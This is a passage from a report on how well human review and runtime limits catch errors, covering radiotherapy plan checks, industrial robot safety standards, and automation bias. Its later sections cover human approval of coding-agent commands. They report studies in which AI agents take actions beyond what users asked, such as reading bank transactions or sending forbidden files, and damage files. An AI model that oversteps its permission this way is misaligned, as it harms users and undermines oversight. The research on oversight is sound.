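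The 38% is a rough figure. A physicist who fixes an error may never report it, which makes the review look less effective than it is. Errors that nobody noticed are also missing from the records, which makes it look more effective. Even a perfect reviewer would still have faced the 51% limit. The same analysis of an international database of 81 events gave a limit of 81%, so the limit depends a good deal on which errors people report.

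To get around the gaps in the records, *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans* (Gopan, Smith and colleagues, 2018) had eight physicists review six mock patient charts containing 17 planted errors. The physicists caught the errors in 67% of reviews (95% confidence interval 58% to 75%). They may have looked harder than usual because the charts were mock ones, and the selection of errors differed from that in the earlier study.

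The differences between types of error are more informative than the average.

| Planted error | Detection rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong beam centre in the reference X-ray image | 93% | 70–99% |
| Planned dose differs from prescribed dose | 92% | 67–99% |
| Invalid quality test | 85% | 58–96% |
| Wrong beam centre in the planning system | 38% | 18–64% |
| Wrong CT scan | 0% | 0–39% |

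A physicist can catch a wrong dose by comparing two numbers. A plan built on the wrong CT scan is harder to catch, because the outlines, the dose and the dose-volume curves all come from that scan and are consistent with one another. The predicted result looks good even though it applies to a different anatomy.

Cancer Care Ontario (2020) nevertheless describes physics plan review as the most sensitive single check, with a detection rate above 60%, though it can still miss many errors. *Combining automatic plan integrity check (APIC) with standard plan document* estimates that even a perfectly performed chart check is only 60% effective, and recommends using software, a standard document and a checklist together.

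Programs can take over comparisons that need no judgment. At one clinic, an automated checker cut reference-dose errors at physics review by 67%, according to *Improving treatment plan evaluation with automation*. But physicists still found about four errors a day, and prescription errors remained common because staff copied the values by hand. Cleveland Clinic's *Automated screening reduces errors in radiation treatment planning* reports that the most serious planning errors fell from 14 in 2014 to 3 in 2015 and stayed at 5 or fewer through 2018. Both results suggest that it helps to fix errors before the plan reaches the reviewer, though neither is a detection rate.

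### When software makes the whole plan

Court and colleagues tested prototype software that does both the outlining and the planning. A user enters the treatment targets, the prescribed dose and the margins, a radiation oncologist approves the request, and the program does the rest. Most remaining opportunities for human error are in the short request form.

The researchers generated plans for 20 prostate patients, five of which contained deliberate mistakes. Some had a prescription of 66 Gy instead of 60. Four had a margin of 3 millimetres on all sides, where the protocol required 4 millimetres at the back and 6 elsewhere, or 5 around the lymph nodes. Five physicists reviewed the finished plans without seeing the form.

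The reviewers did fairly well on prescriptions. Four of the five noticed the wrong dose in the first ten patients, three noticed it in the second ten, and none objected to a correct dose. The paper gives the overall rate as 80%, although it appears nearer 70% from these counts.

Margins went badly. Two physicists never commented on them and missed all four errors. The other three caught all four, but they also objected to most of the correct plans:

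| Physicist | Wrong margins caught | Correct margins rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | 14 of 16 |
| B | 4 of 4 | 11 of 16 |
| C | 4 of 4 | 6 of 16 |
| D and E | 0 of 4 | 0 of 16 |

If one plan in 100 had a wrong margin, even physicist C would reject about 37 good plans for each bad one. Physicist A would be barely distinguishable from someone who rejected every plan.

The reviewers had the expertise and could see the plans on their screens, but they had no reliable way to measure the margins. Two used the ruler in the planning software, which is awkward for a margin that surrounds an irregular shape in three dimensions. Another recreated the margins in a second program, but different programs draw them slightly differently, which can look like an error. Adding a reference outline didn't help either.

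For half of the patients, the researchers put the answer in the target's name, which ended in "StandardMargin" or "NonStandardMargin". This made no difference to the results. The physicists may not have expected to find such information there. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three conditions, and in their terms the cue was available, but the reviewers did not notice it or did not use it.

The mistake was easy to miss because the software had planned for the wrong target, and the predicted dose-volume curve met the objectives for that target. When measured on the correct target, the dose that 98% of the prostate volume received fell from a median of 59.0 Gy to 56.2 Gy, below the required 57 Gy.

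All five physicists worked at the same institution, and the study had few planted errors. It also left out the physician's review and gave the physicists no special checklist. But the physicists raised many other concerns, so they seem to have examined the plans in detail, and automation bias is probably not the main explanation.

### The 2005 overdoses in New York

In March 2005, a hospital in Manhattan was treating a man for cancer at the base of the tongue, and his physician asked for a revised plan that would spare his teeth. *The New York Times* reported in 2010 that the planning computer crashed while a physicist was saving the revision, and the instructions for the collimator's leaves were lost. The physician approved the plan, and the machine irradiated the man with the leaves wide open at each of the next three sessions.

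The patient received about 13 Gy in each of three treatments instead of 2 Gy, for a total of about 39 Gy instead of 6. He died of his injuries in 2007. The treatment console showed that the leaves were open, but the therapists did not notice.

A test run on a detector before the first session would have caught the error and prevented all three overdoses. Staff did the test after the third session, and it revealed the open leaves. A second physicist who looked at the shape of the beam in the saved plan would probably have caught the error too.

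At a hospital in Brooklyn, also in 2005, staff left out a metal wedge that should have weakened the beam for a woman with breast cancer. She received about three times the prescribed dose on each of 27 days. Repeated checks of her records missed the error. Measuring the dose on her skin at the first session would have exposed it.

In both cases, the machine delivered a different dose from the one the physician had approved, and more careful thought about the intended dose could not have prevented this. *Chasing Zero Harm in Radiation Oncology* describes how official recommendations began to strongly endorse testing a plan before the first treatment, instead of within the first three, after the national press reported serious harm to a patient.

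Clinics can also compare the plan with the machine's own log. *Catching errors with patient specific pretreatment machine log* describes a program that checked the recorded positions of the machine's beam-shaping leaves during test runs. It found 14 errors that changed the dose in 912 checks, or about one in every 65 checks.

Such tests can miss errors in the plan itself, and *Chasing Zero Harm* calls measurement a weak check compared with review by colleagues. A detector can confirm that the machine delivers the plan, but if the plan has the wrong margin or comes from the wrong scan, the machine will still deliver it accurately and pass the test.

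### Judging the predicted result

Radiotherapy reviewers approve a predicted dose and leave the 21,600 leaf positions to software. This avoids the problem with long plans described in the first section, where each added step raises the chance of a flaw. A slightly misplaced leaf matters only if it changes the dose, and the prediction shows that change if the calculation includes the misplaced position.

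This is possible because physicists understand very well how radiation deposits energy in tissue, and they measure each machine's beam before using it on patients. They can also describe most of what matters about a plan in a few numbers, with limits based on earlier patients' outcomes. A second program can recalculate the dose, so the reviewer does not have to trust the planner's own account of its plan. Armstrong worried about having to trust a tool AI in this way, because an innocent-looking list of steps could hide a terrible outcome. The machine can also run the whole plan without a patient, so staff can compare the predicted dose with a measurement before anyone is at risk.

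Surgery meets these conditions only in part. A surgeon can judge how an implant will sit in rigid bone, but nobody can predict as precisely how a bowel will stretch under a needle. Predictions may be much worse for a company's new pricing policy or a large change to a software project, and people may disagree about which results are good.

Even in radiotherapy, the prediction is only as accurate as the scan, outlines and margins it is based on. Court and colleagues are therefore changing their software to prevent margin errors at the start. Each clinic will be able to set its usual margins as defaults, and anyone who changes them will immediately see a warning that later reviewers may not catch a mistake.

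## Industrial robots: safety limits that do not depend on plan review

Radiotherapy staff review a plan for every patient, but a factory robot may repeat one program thousands of times a day without anyone approving each movement. Somebody tests the program once, and after that safety depends on *runtime limits*, which are bounds on speed, force or area that apply during operation regardless of the program. These limits can protect people even if no reviewer caught a bad plan.

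An accident at a Ford plant in Michigan on 25 January 1979 showed why robots need safety limits that do not depend on plan review. Robots there picked parts from shelves, and the automated inventory system had a problem that day (Posch, 2026, *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*). Robert Williams, a worker, climbed into the racks to get parts himself, and a robot struck and killed him. Reviewing the robot's program would probably not have revealed the danger, because the movement was harmless unless somebody was in the way.

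### Teaching, testing and starting a robot

ISO 10218, the main international standard for factory robots, has two parts, both revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot alone, which ISO (2025) treats as an incomplete machine. Part 2 covers the finished application and the *cell*, which is the robot's work area, including its guards and other equipment. According to IDEC, which makes safety switches, the application includes the workpieces and the task program as well as the robot and its tool.

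A technician teaching a robot to weld seat frames enters the cell with a handheld panel, guides the arm to each welding point and saves the position. Meanwhile, a safety function limits the robot to 250 millimetres per second, about a sixth of walking speed. The technician also holds a three-position *enabling switch*, and the robot can move only while the switch is in the middle position. Letting go or squeezing hard stops the robot, because a frightened person may do either.

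The technician then runs the whole program slowly and watches. If the arm heads somewhere unexpected and the technician takes half a second to react, it travels about 12 centimetres, compared with a metre at two metres per second. The technician is both planner and reviewer, and reviews the plan by watching the robot carry it out. The slow run will reveal a wrong welding point, but perhaps not that a part will fly out of the gripper at full speed.

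To start automatic operation, the technician leaves the cell, closes the door and presses a start control outside. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces the EU's current machinery rules in January 2027, requires a deliberate action of this kind in most cases. The operator must be able to make sure that nobody is in the danger zone, or the control system must prevent a start while somebody is there. If neither is possible, a warning must give people time to leave or to prevent the start. The start control is therefore a gate at which the operator mainly checks that the cell is empty.

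After that, the equipment protects people without relying on anyone's judgment. If someone opens the door, a switch triggers a *protective stop*. If a person could reach the arm before it stops, a lock must keep the door closed until the danger has passed.

### How reliable a stop has to be

Another standard, ISO 13849-1, grades safety functions by *performance level*, from a (lowest) to e (highest). Each level corresponds to a range for the probability of a dangerous failure per hour, meaning one that leaves the function unable to protect people. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* lists the default levels for four functions in ISO 10218-2:

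| Safety function | What it does | Default level | Dangerous failures per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Ends all hazardous functions when somebody presses the button | c | 1 to 3 |
| Protective stop | Ends hazardous functions when, for example, somebody opens the door | d | 0.1 to 1 |
| Enabling switch | Triggers a protective stop when the technician releases or squeezes it | d | 0.1 to 1 |
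| Reduced speed | Keeps the robot at or below 250 mm/s | d | 0.1 to 1 |

At the highest failure rate allowed at level d, the protective stop in a cell that runs 6,000 hours a year would fail dangerously about once in 167 years. A plant with 500 such cells could have three of these failures a year. A failure can injure someone only if a person needs the stop before the staff discover that it is broken.

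If staff tested the stop every 24 hours, and only the test revealed failures, the stop would fail about once in every 80,000 times it was needed. The physicists who reviewed mock radiotherapy charts missed a third of the planted errors. The stop has the easier task, since it only has to respond to an open door, while the physicists had to judge whether a treatment plan was right. Still, the comparison explains why engineers prefer to reduce a safety question to something a switch can detect.

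The emergency stop has the lowest default level of the four. It works only if somebody notices the danger and reaches the button in time, so the EU regulation treats emergency stops as a backup to other safeguards, not a substitute for them.

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required performance level d for nearly all safety-related control functions. The new edition sets a default level for each function, and designers can use it or justify a different one with a more thorough risk assessment. Robots too weak to pose a significant hazard are in a separate class, which usually requires level b. The new Part 1 also requires more than 20 safety functions, while the old one required only a few, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*.

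A performance level does not measure whether the designer set up the safety function correctly. Even a sensor that never fails will not protect a person if it is so close to the robot that the person can reach the arm before it stops.

### How far away a person has to be

Some robots work without a fence. One method in ISO 10218-2, *speed and separation monitoring*, uses sensors to track people and stops the robot before anyone can touch it while it is moving. The formula comes from an earlier specification, ISO/TS 15066, and *A Path for Realistic Human-Robot Collaboration* (2019) gives it as

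S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

S_h is the distance the person covers while the robot reacts and stops, S_r is how far the robot travels while reacting, and S_s is its stopping distance. C is how far a hand can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s while the robot moves towards the person at 1.0 m/s. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop, during which it travels 0.15 metres. With margins of 0.2 metres in total,

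S = 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) + 1.0 × 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 1.09 metres.

The person accounts for 0.64 metres of this. If the person comes closer than 1.09 metres, the robot makes a protective stop, and it can restart by itself once the person has moved away.

A robot can also slow down as someone approaches, which shortens the distance it needs. The table assumes the same braking strength and reaction time at every speed.

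| Robot speed | Person's travel | Robot's travel | Margins | Required distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.28 m | 0.03 m | 0.20 m | 0.51 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.40 m | 0.09 m | 0.20 m | 0.69 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.64 m | 0.25 m | 0.20 m | 1.09 m |
| 2.0 m/s | 1.12 m | 0.80 m | 0.20 m | 2.12 m |

The required distance depends heavily on reaction time. At 1.0 m/s, it would rise from 1.09 to 2.13 metres if an elaborate vision system took 0.5 seconds instead of 0.1 to detect a person. It also depends on the assumed walking speed. For somebody running at 3 m/s, it would be 1.65 metres even with 0.1-second detection.

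The formula does not include the robot's task or why it is moving. At a given speed, the required distance is the same for a badly written program as for a good one, so the designer doesn't have to know which is running.

Another method, *power and force limiting*, allows contact but keeps it too gentle to injure. ISO 10218-2 distinguishes between clamping a person's hand against a table and bumping a person's arm that can move away, and it limits both force and pressure. Pressure matters because a 100-newton push spread over ten square centimetres exerts 10 newtons per square centimetre, while the same push through the tip of a screwdriver might exert 1,000. The tool's effect on pressure is one reason why, as IDEC explains, only an application can count as collaborative, not a robot by itself.

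### A simple controller behind a complex one

Computer scientists have extended this approach to machines whose controllers are too complex to verify. In the *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha described in 2001, a complex controller normally runs the machine, but a simple, verified one takes over before the machine can leave its safe region. The introductory paper *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) notes that the main controller can be a neural network, conventional software or a human pilot.

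For example, a warehouse trolley might have a learned planner, a top speed of 2 m/s, and a simple controller that can only brake, at 2 m/s². Stopping from top speed takes v²/2a = 1 metre. A decision program checks the trolley ten times a second, and the trolley can travel 0.2 metres between checks. The program must therefore hand control to the braking controller if the trolley is at top speed and 1.2 metres or less from a wall. At 1.1 metres, the planner might still be about to turn away, but if the program waited until the next check, the trolley might be too close to stop.

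The protective stop of a robot that shares space with people works in much the same way. The stop acts as the simple controller, and the separation distance marks the edge of the safe region.

Simplex suits learned planners because engineers need to verify only the decision program, the simple controller and the sensors those two rely on. They don't have to understand why the planner chose a route, and its developer can retrain it without changing the parts that keep people safe. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex partly because complete verification of realistic systems with learned components is still infeasible. According to *GURU* (2026), engineers already use the pattern in flight control and spacecraft.

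*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that doesn't require even the backup controller to be verified in advance. Before each step, the backup proposes a series of commands that would bring the machine to safety after the main controller's next command. If a program confirms that the whole series is safe, the machine takes the step and stores the series as its escape plan. Otherwise it follows the escape plan from the step before. In simulated groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks, the method provably prevented collisions even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. A program could review a new plan at every step because "safe" was defined precisely by the aircraft's positions.

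Many kinds of harm have no such definition. A robot can pack the wrong medicine or pour cleaning fluid into soup without exceeding any limit on speed, force or distance. Engineers could add a rule for each mistake they think of, but they can't define in advance everything that counts as sensible cooking. Someone still has to judge the plan or the result in such cases.

The guarantee also depends on what the decision program can detect. If it relies on a neural network to recognise people in a camera image, the safety system depends on the kind of component that Simplex was supposed to make harmless. A backup that shares a fault with the main controller may also fail at the same moment. *GURU* reports that in nuclear plants, the main concern about common failures in digital control systems is a software fault present in every identical copy. The usual defence is to build the main controller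 and its backup differently.

Frequent takeovers also reduce performance. In the traditional design, the simple controller keeps control permanently once it takes over. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) developed a version that returns control to the neural controller when it is safe and uses the takeovers to retrain it. They tested this version on several systems, including a rover among obstacles and an artificial pancreas.

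### What the EU requires of machines that learn

The EU regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and includes rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy. Their control systems must not make the machines act beyond their defined task and movement space. People must be able to correct the machines at all times to keep them safe. Software-based safety systems must be able to record data on their safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover behaviour changes that are foreseeable at the time of sale.

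A manufacturer can enforce the movement space with a runtime limit, such as a safety controller that stops the arm at a boundary. The defined task is harder to enforce, especially when an instruction like "tidy the workshop" leaves almost everything open. A specific task like "weld these twelve points" is easy to check.

Where relevant, the machine must also communicate to operators what it is going to do and why, in a form they can understand, but this provision does not require it to wait for their approval. The same list of ergonomic principles in the regulation requires designers to avoid monitoring that needs lengthy concentration, so a design should not depend on an operator watching every movement either.

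Manufacturers assess most machinery themselves. But an independent assessor must examine safety components that have self-evolving behaviour, use machine learning and ensure a safety function. If such a system is built into a machine, the requirement covers only that system. If a neural network plans an arm's movements and a conventional laser scanner triggers its stops, this rule does not require an outside assessment of the planner. It would apply if a self-evolving network detected whether a person was too close. That division makes sense as long as the safety function can catch everything dangerous the planner might do.

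It is unclear what "self-evolving" means, because the regulation doesn't define it and most machine-learning systems learn during development but no longer change once customers use them (Cristal Standards, 2025). The recitals in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) explain the law's purpose. One exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and only executes certain automated functions, which seems to favour excluding a network that no longer changes. But another justifies outside assessment by these systems' opacity and dependence on data, and a frozen network is just as opaque as one that is still learning. A manufacturer of a camera system that recognises people could reasonably read the law either way.

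In July 2026, the European Union also changed its AI Act so that most of the act's requirements for high-risk AI will no longer apply directly to machines. Instead, the European Commission must write corresponding requirements into the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. KAN, a German body for occupational safety and standards, reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the change was contentious for a long time. In *AI omnibus* (2026), the industry association DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the end of double assessments, saying it would save a typical smaller company up to €600,000 in the first year. EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

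On 7 September 2026, the EU recognised the new ISO 10218 as a way to show compliance, but under the old Machinery Directive, which expires in January. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that until recognised standards for the new rules exist, manufacturers must base their risk assessments on current technical standards and also consider the state of science and technology.

### Robots driven by general AI models

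Some robots now use a general AI model that turns camera images and spoken instructions into movements. For an arm bolted to the floor, much of the established approach to safety still works, because the fence and the protective stop function the same way whether a person or a model chooses the movements.

A robot without a fixed program is harder to test, because a technician has no program to run in slow motion. ISO 10218 also treats the task program and workpieces as part of the application to be assessed. A robot that picks up a screwdriver on its own has changed the application, and force limits that were safe for its padded gripper may no longer prevent injury. A designer could restrict the robot to approved tools, but that would remove some of the flexibility that made the general model attractive.

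Cutting the power makes an ordinary robot arm safe, but it may make a humanoid robot fall, since many humanoids need power to stay upright. If the centre of mass of a 70-kilogram robot drops by 0.7 metres, the fall releases about 480 joules, as much as a ten-kilogram toolbox falling almost five metres. A robot 1.7 metres tall could also land on a person standing 1.09 metres away, the distance that was enough for the arm.

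It is widely agreed that existing standards don't cover self-balancing robots. The engineering association IEEE (2025) found that most robot standards assume machines that are fixed or stable without active balancing. BSI, the British standards body, says that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of robots moving around, and that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance themselves. A new standard, ISO 25785-1, would cover self-balancing robots in industry, but ISO lists it as a committee draft. Robots in homes need separate rules, because ISO 10218 excludes consumer products.

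Companies may not wait for the standards. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to leave their cages within 18 months and warns that the rules are nowhere near ready. People in the industry also disagree about what would make humanoids safe. Koetsier quotes Erikk Cass of iMerit, which sells data services to AI developers, as saying that a robot that has to rely on collision avoidance has already gone wrong in an earlier decision. Cass wants companies to show that their robots keep learning from failures, and thinks humanoids are about a decade behind self-driving cars in the data systems this requires. In Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026), Daniele Pucci, who runs a humanoid maker, puts more weight on the worst case, distinguishing a machine that is safe even then from one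 that is clever on average.

Both are probably right about different harms. A robot might learn from failures not to pour cleaning fluid into soup, which no force limit can prevent. But a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and behaves well in 99.99% of them would still make about one bad movement a day, so it needs a limit that works when that happens.

For a humanoid, such a limit also needs a safe way to stop. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that automation teams should define approved exit states for autonomous robots, so that a robot responds correctly when it loses permission to continue. A humanoid carrying a hot pan might have to put it down, step away from people and crouch before it switches off. Its backup controller would have to find a clear surface and keep the robot balanced, so it would be far more complex than a brake and much harder to verify.

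## Repeated approvals and loss of attention

A person who has approved a hundred harmless plans will probably read the next one less carefully, whereas a robot's speed limit works as well on the ten-thousandth movement as on the first. Reading less carefully is, up to a point, a sensible use of time. Suppose one in 1,000 of a coding agent's commands is dangerous, and a programmer takes 20 seconds to check each one. That is about five and a half hours of checking per dangerous command. Approving the other 999 without reading them would give the same result sooner.

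Psychologists studied this loss of attention long before coding agents existed. They found that people check less when a machine is usually right, when they have been watching for a long time, and when what they are looking for is rare. Somebody who approves an agent's commands all day is often in all three situations at once.

### Relying on a machine that is usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without looking for evidence against it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a well-known experiment on it in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes how 80 students did a simplified version of a pilot's work. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button when certain events occurred. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended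 a response. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions six times. Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, although the gauges or map contradicted them, and almost a quarter of these students followed all six.

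The aid was still useful overall, since students who had it responded correctly to about 89% of events, compared with 84% for those without it. Students with the aid underestimated it, thinking on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%.

Professionals make similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes a flight simulation in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine in response to a false fire message. Afterwards, they said such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire.

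In another experiment, Skitka tested several remedies on 144 students. Working in pairs did not reduce errors, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction or telling students during training that they must verify. Students who were taught about automation bias followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. The second person in each pair also had arithmetic problems to solve, so a second reviewer with nothing else to do might be more useful.

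Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training cannot prevent it, although Skitka's result suggests that training can reduce it. The review also found that people monitor automation poorly mainly when other tasks compete for their attention. Programmers are normally in that situation when a permission prompt interrupts other work.

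### Long watches and rare targets

Attention also declines with time. In experiments that the psychologist Norman Mackworth published in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a dial for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed roughly 15% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. Unlike the pointer's movements, every permission prompt requires a response, but it is nearly always the same click.

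People also miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search images somewhat like those at an airport baggage check. They missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), replicated this result but thought it had a simpler explanation. Twenty people searched 1,400 displays for a tool among toys, fruit, clothes and birds. One group missed 10% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 31% when only 2% did. The other group could press a key to reverse their previous answer, and their misses rose only from 4% to 10%, which could be chance. Many people had evidently seen the tool just after pressing "absent".

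A coding agent could apply this by waiting a few seconds after each approval so that users can undo it if they regret it. But this would help only with dangers they had noticed. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe found in 2009 that people searching more realistic baggage images still missed many rare targets when they could correct themselves. The evidence from professionals is also mixed. Fleck and Mitroff cite a large study of radiologists that found no significant effect of rarity, while Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite later studies that found an effect in radiologists and airport screeners.

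*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less ready to report one, but they were not measurably worse at telling targets from other objects. A plan reviewer who changed in the same way would, for example, go from catching 90% of harmful plans and refusing 5% of good ones to catching 73% and refusing 1%, a move down the table in the first section. The true effect may be smaller than the published one, because the largest shifts came from small studies, a possible sign of publication bias.

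The shift was larger when people learned after each answer whether they had been right. Someone who approves a command and sees nothing go wrong gets similar feedback, which may strengthen the habit of approving.

In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed missed rare targets mainly to wandering attention. If they are right, shorter sessions might help more than reminders that danger is possible.

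In most of the comparisons that Caruso and colleagues analysed, targets appeared in 2% to 5% of displays. Dangerous commands are probably much rarer than that in ordinary programming, and detection can fall a lot further as targets become rarer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

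### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on permission prompts in Claude Code. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no harm.

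The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier in auto mode stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode stopped 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers stopped six that auto mode allowed. By subtraction, both stopped 137 commands and neither stopped 110.

| | Auto mode stopped it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
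| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both, they would have stopped 943 instead of 937. Adding the human would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode's classifier also stopped, but only 5% of those it missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of six. The commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too, so human reviewers are a poor backup for it.

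Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands that came early in a session but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate did not change. This looks like the decline Mackworth found. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been faster or less careful from the start.

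Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it published the study in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing of their own to lose and may have been careless. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

The announcement also gives no false rejection rate for either reviewer. Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, reports a blocked action in only about 10% of sessions, so auto mode clearly doesn't block everything. But this figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were correct.

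Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, even though people in one study missed 86% of dangerous commands. An engineer who examines one planned change to a live database, and knows what could go wrong, is in a very different position from a tester at the sixtieth prompt of a session. The study did not measure how well such an engineer would do.

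### What approval rates can and cannot show

In ordinary use, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click without reading. But a high approval rate doesn't show that they missed anything harmful, since even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if only one in 1,000 were dangerous.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. This suggests that they pay more attention to plans than to single commands, but not that they are good at spotting dangerous plans, since they may reject a plan because it uses the wrong library or does more than they wanted. People who ask for a plan before work begins have probably also decided to read it.

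If the testers in the experiment refused 3% of ordinary commands, the same share of prompts that users reject, their sensitivity by the formula in the first section would be about 0.8, compared with 2.9 for the hypothetical reviewer there. The testers would then have been not only reluctant to object but also poor at telling dangerous commands from safe ones, as people are when they don't read them. This estimate is rough because it combines two different groups of people.

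Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt to run *python3 setup.py* looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

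Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model classified 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval as containing a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the experiment only weakly, because users chose their own mode and the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions.

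*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of software practitioners in which 48% of the 107 people who answered questions about permissions said they read requests carefully. About a fifth said they approved requests by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. These figures are self-reported, so the real ones may be worse. Salerno and colleagues warn against tools that learn a user's preferences from past approvals, because repeated approval may reflect tiredness or a deadline rather than a considered policy.

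### Independent measurements

Two independent studies found much higher detection rates than Anthropic did. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. People who had to approve every action stopped 60% of these overreaching actions.

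Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one example, the user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asks to send a file built from the raw invoices. With a conventional prompt, the volunteers stopped 45% of the forbidden requests.

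| Study and type of prompt | Reviewers | Harmful or unauthorised requests | Share of these stopped | Acceptable requests stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan, every action prompted | 34 | 7 of 18 | 60% | 6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 20 | 6 of 12 | 45% | 8% |
| Hossain and colleagues, prompt that explains consequences | 20 | 6 of 12 | 76% | 14% |
| Anthropic, ordinary permission prompts | 1,053 | 1 per session | 13.6% | Not reported |

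Detection was lowest where harmful requests were rarest, which fits the research on rare targets. But the studies also differed in other ways. Yan's participants read plain descriptions instead of commands, and may not have minded some of the extra actions. Of those who reviewed every action themselves, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% allowed a public post saying that the user was travelling.

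In both independent studies, people made fewer than 20 decisions and at least a third of the requests were bad. Neither could show what happens after hundreds of harmless prompts, so their detection rates are probably higher than they would be in everyday use. Anthropic's figure may be too low for people protecting their own work. No independent team seems to have repeated Anthropic's experiment.

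Hossain and colleagues also show that a better prompt can help people detect forbidden requests. They tested four versions. The second added the exact details of the action, and the third added the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps. The fourth presented the same facts as the third but explained how the earlier steps led to the consequence of the pending action. People approved 55% of forbidden requests with the first version, 43% with the second, 33% with the third and 24% with the fourth.

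Most of the improvement came from the extra information. The advantage of the fourth version over the third was uncertain, with a 95% interval from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to four points more. Sensitivity rose from about 1.3 with the first version to 1.8 with the fourth, which means reviewers were better at telling safe from unsafe, not just more willing to object. But the median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16. For someone who gets 100 prompts a day, reading time would rise from 27 minutes to 55, so the longer prompts are practical only if there are fewer of them.

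### Fewer and better-timed approvals

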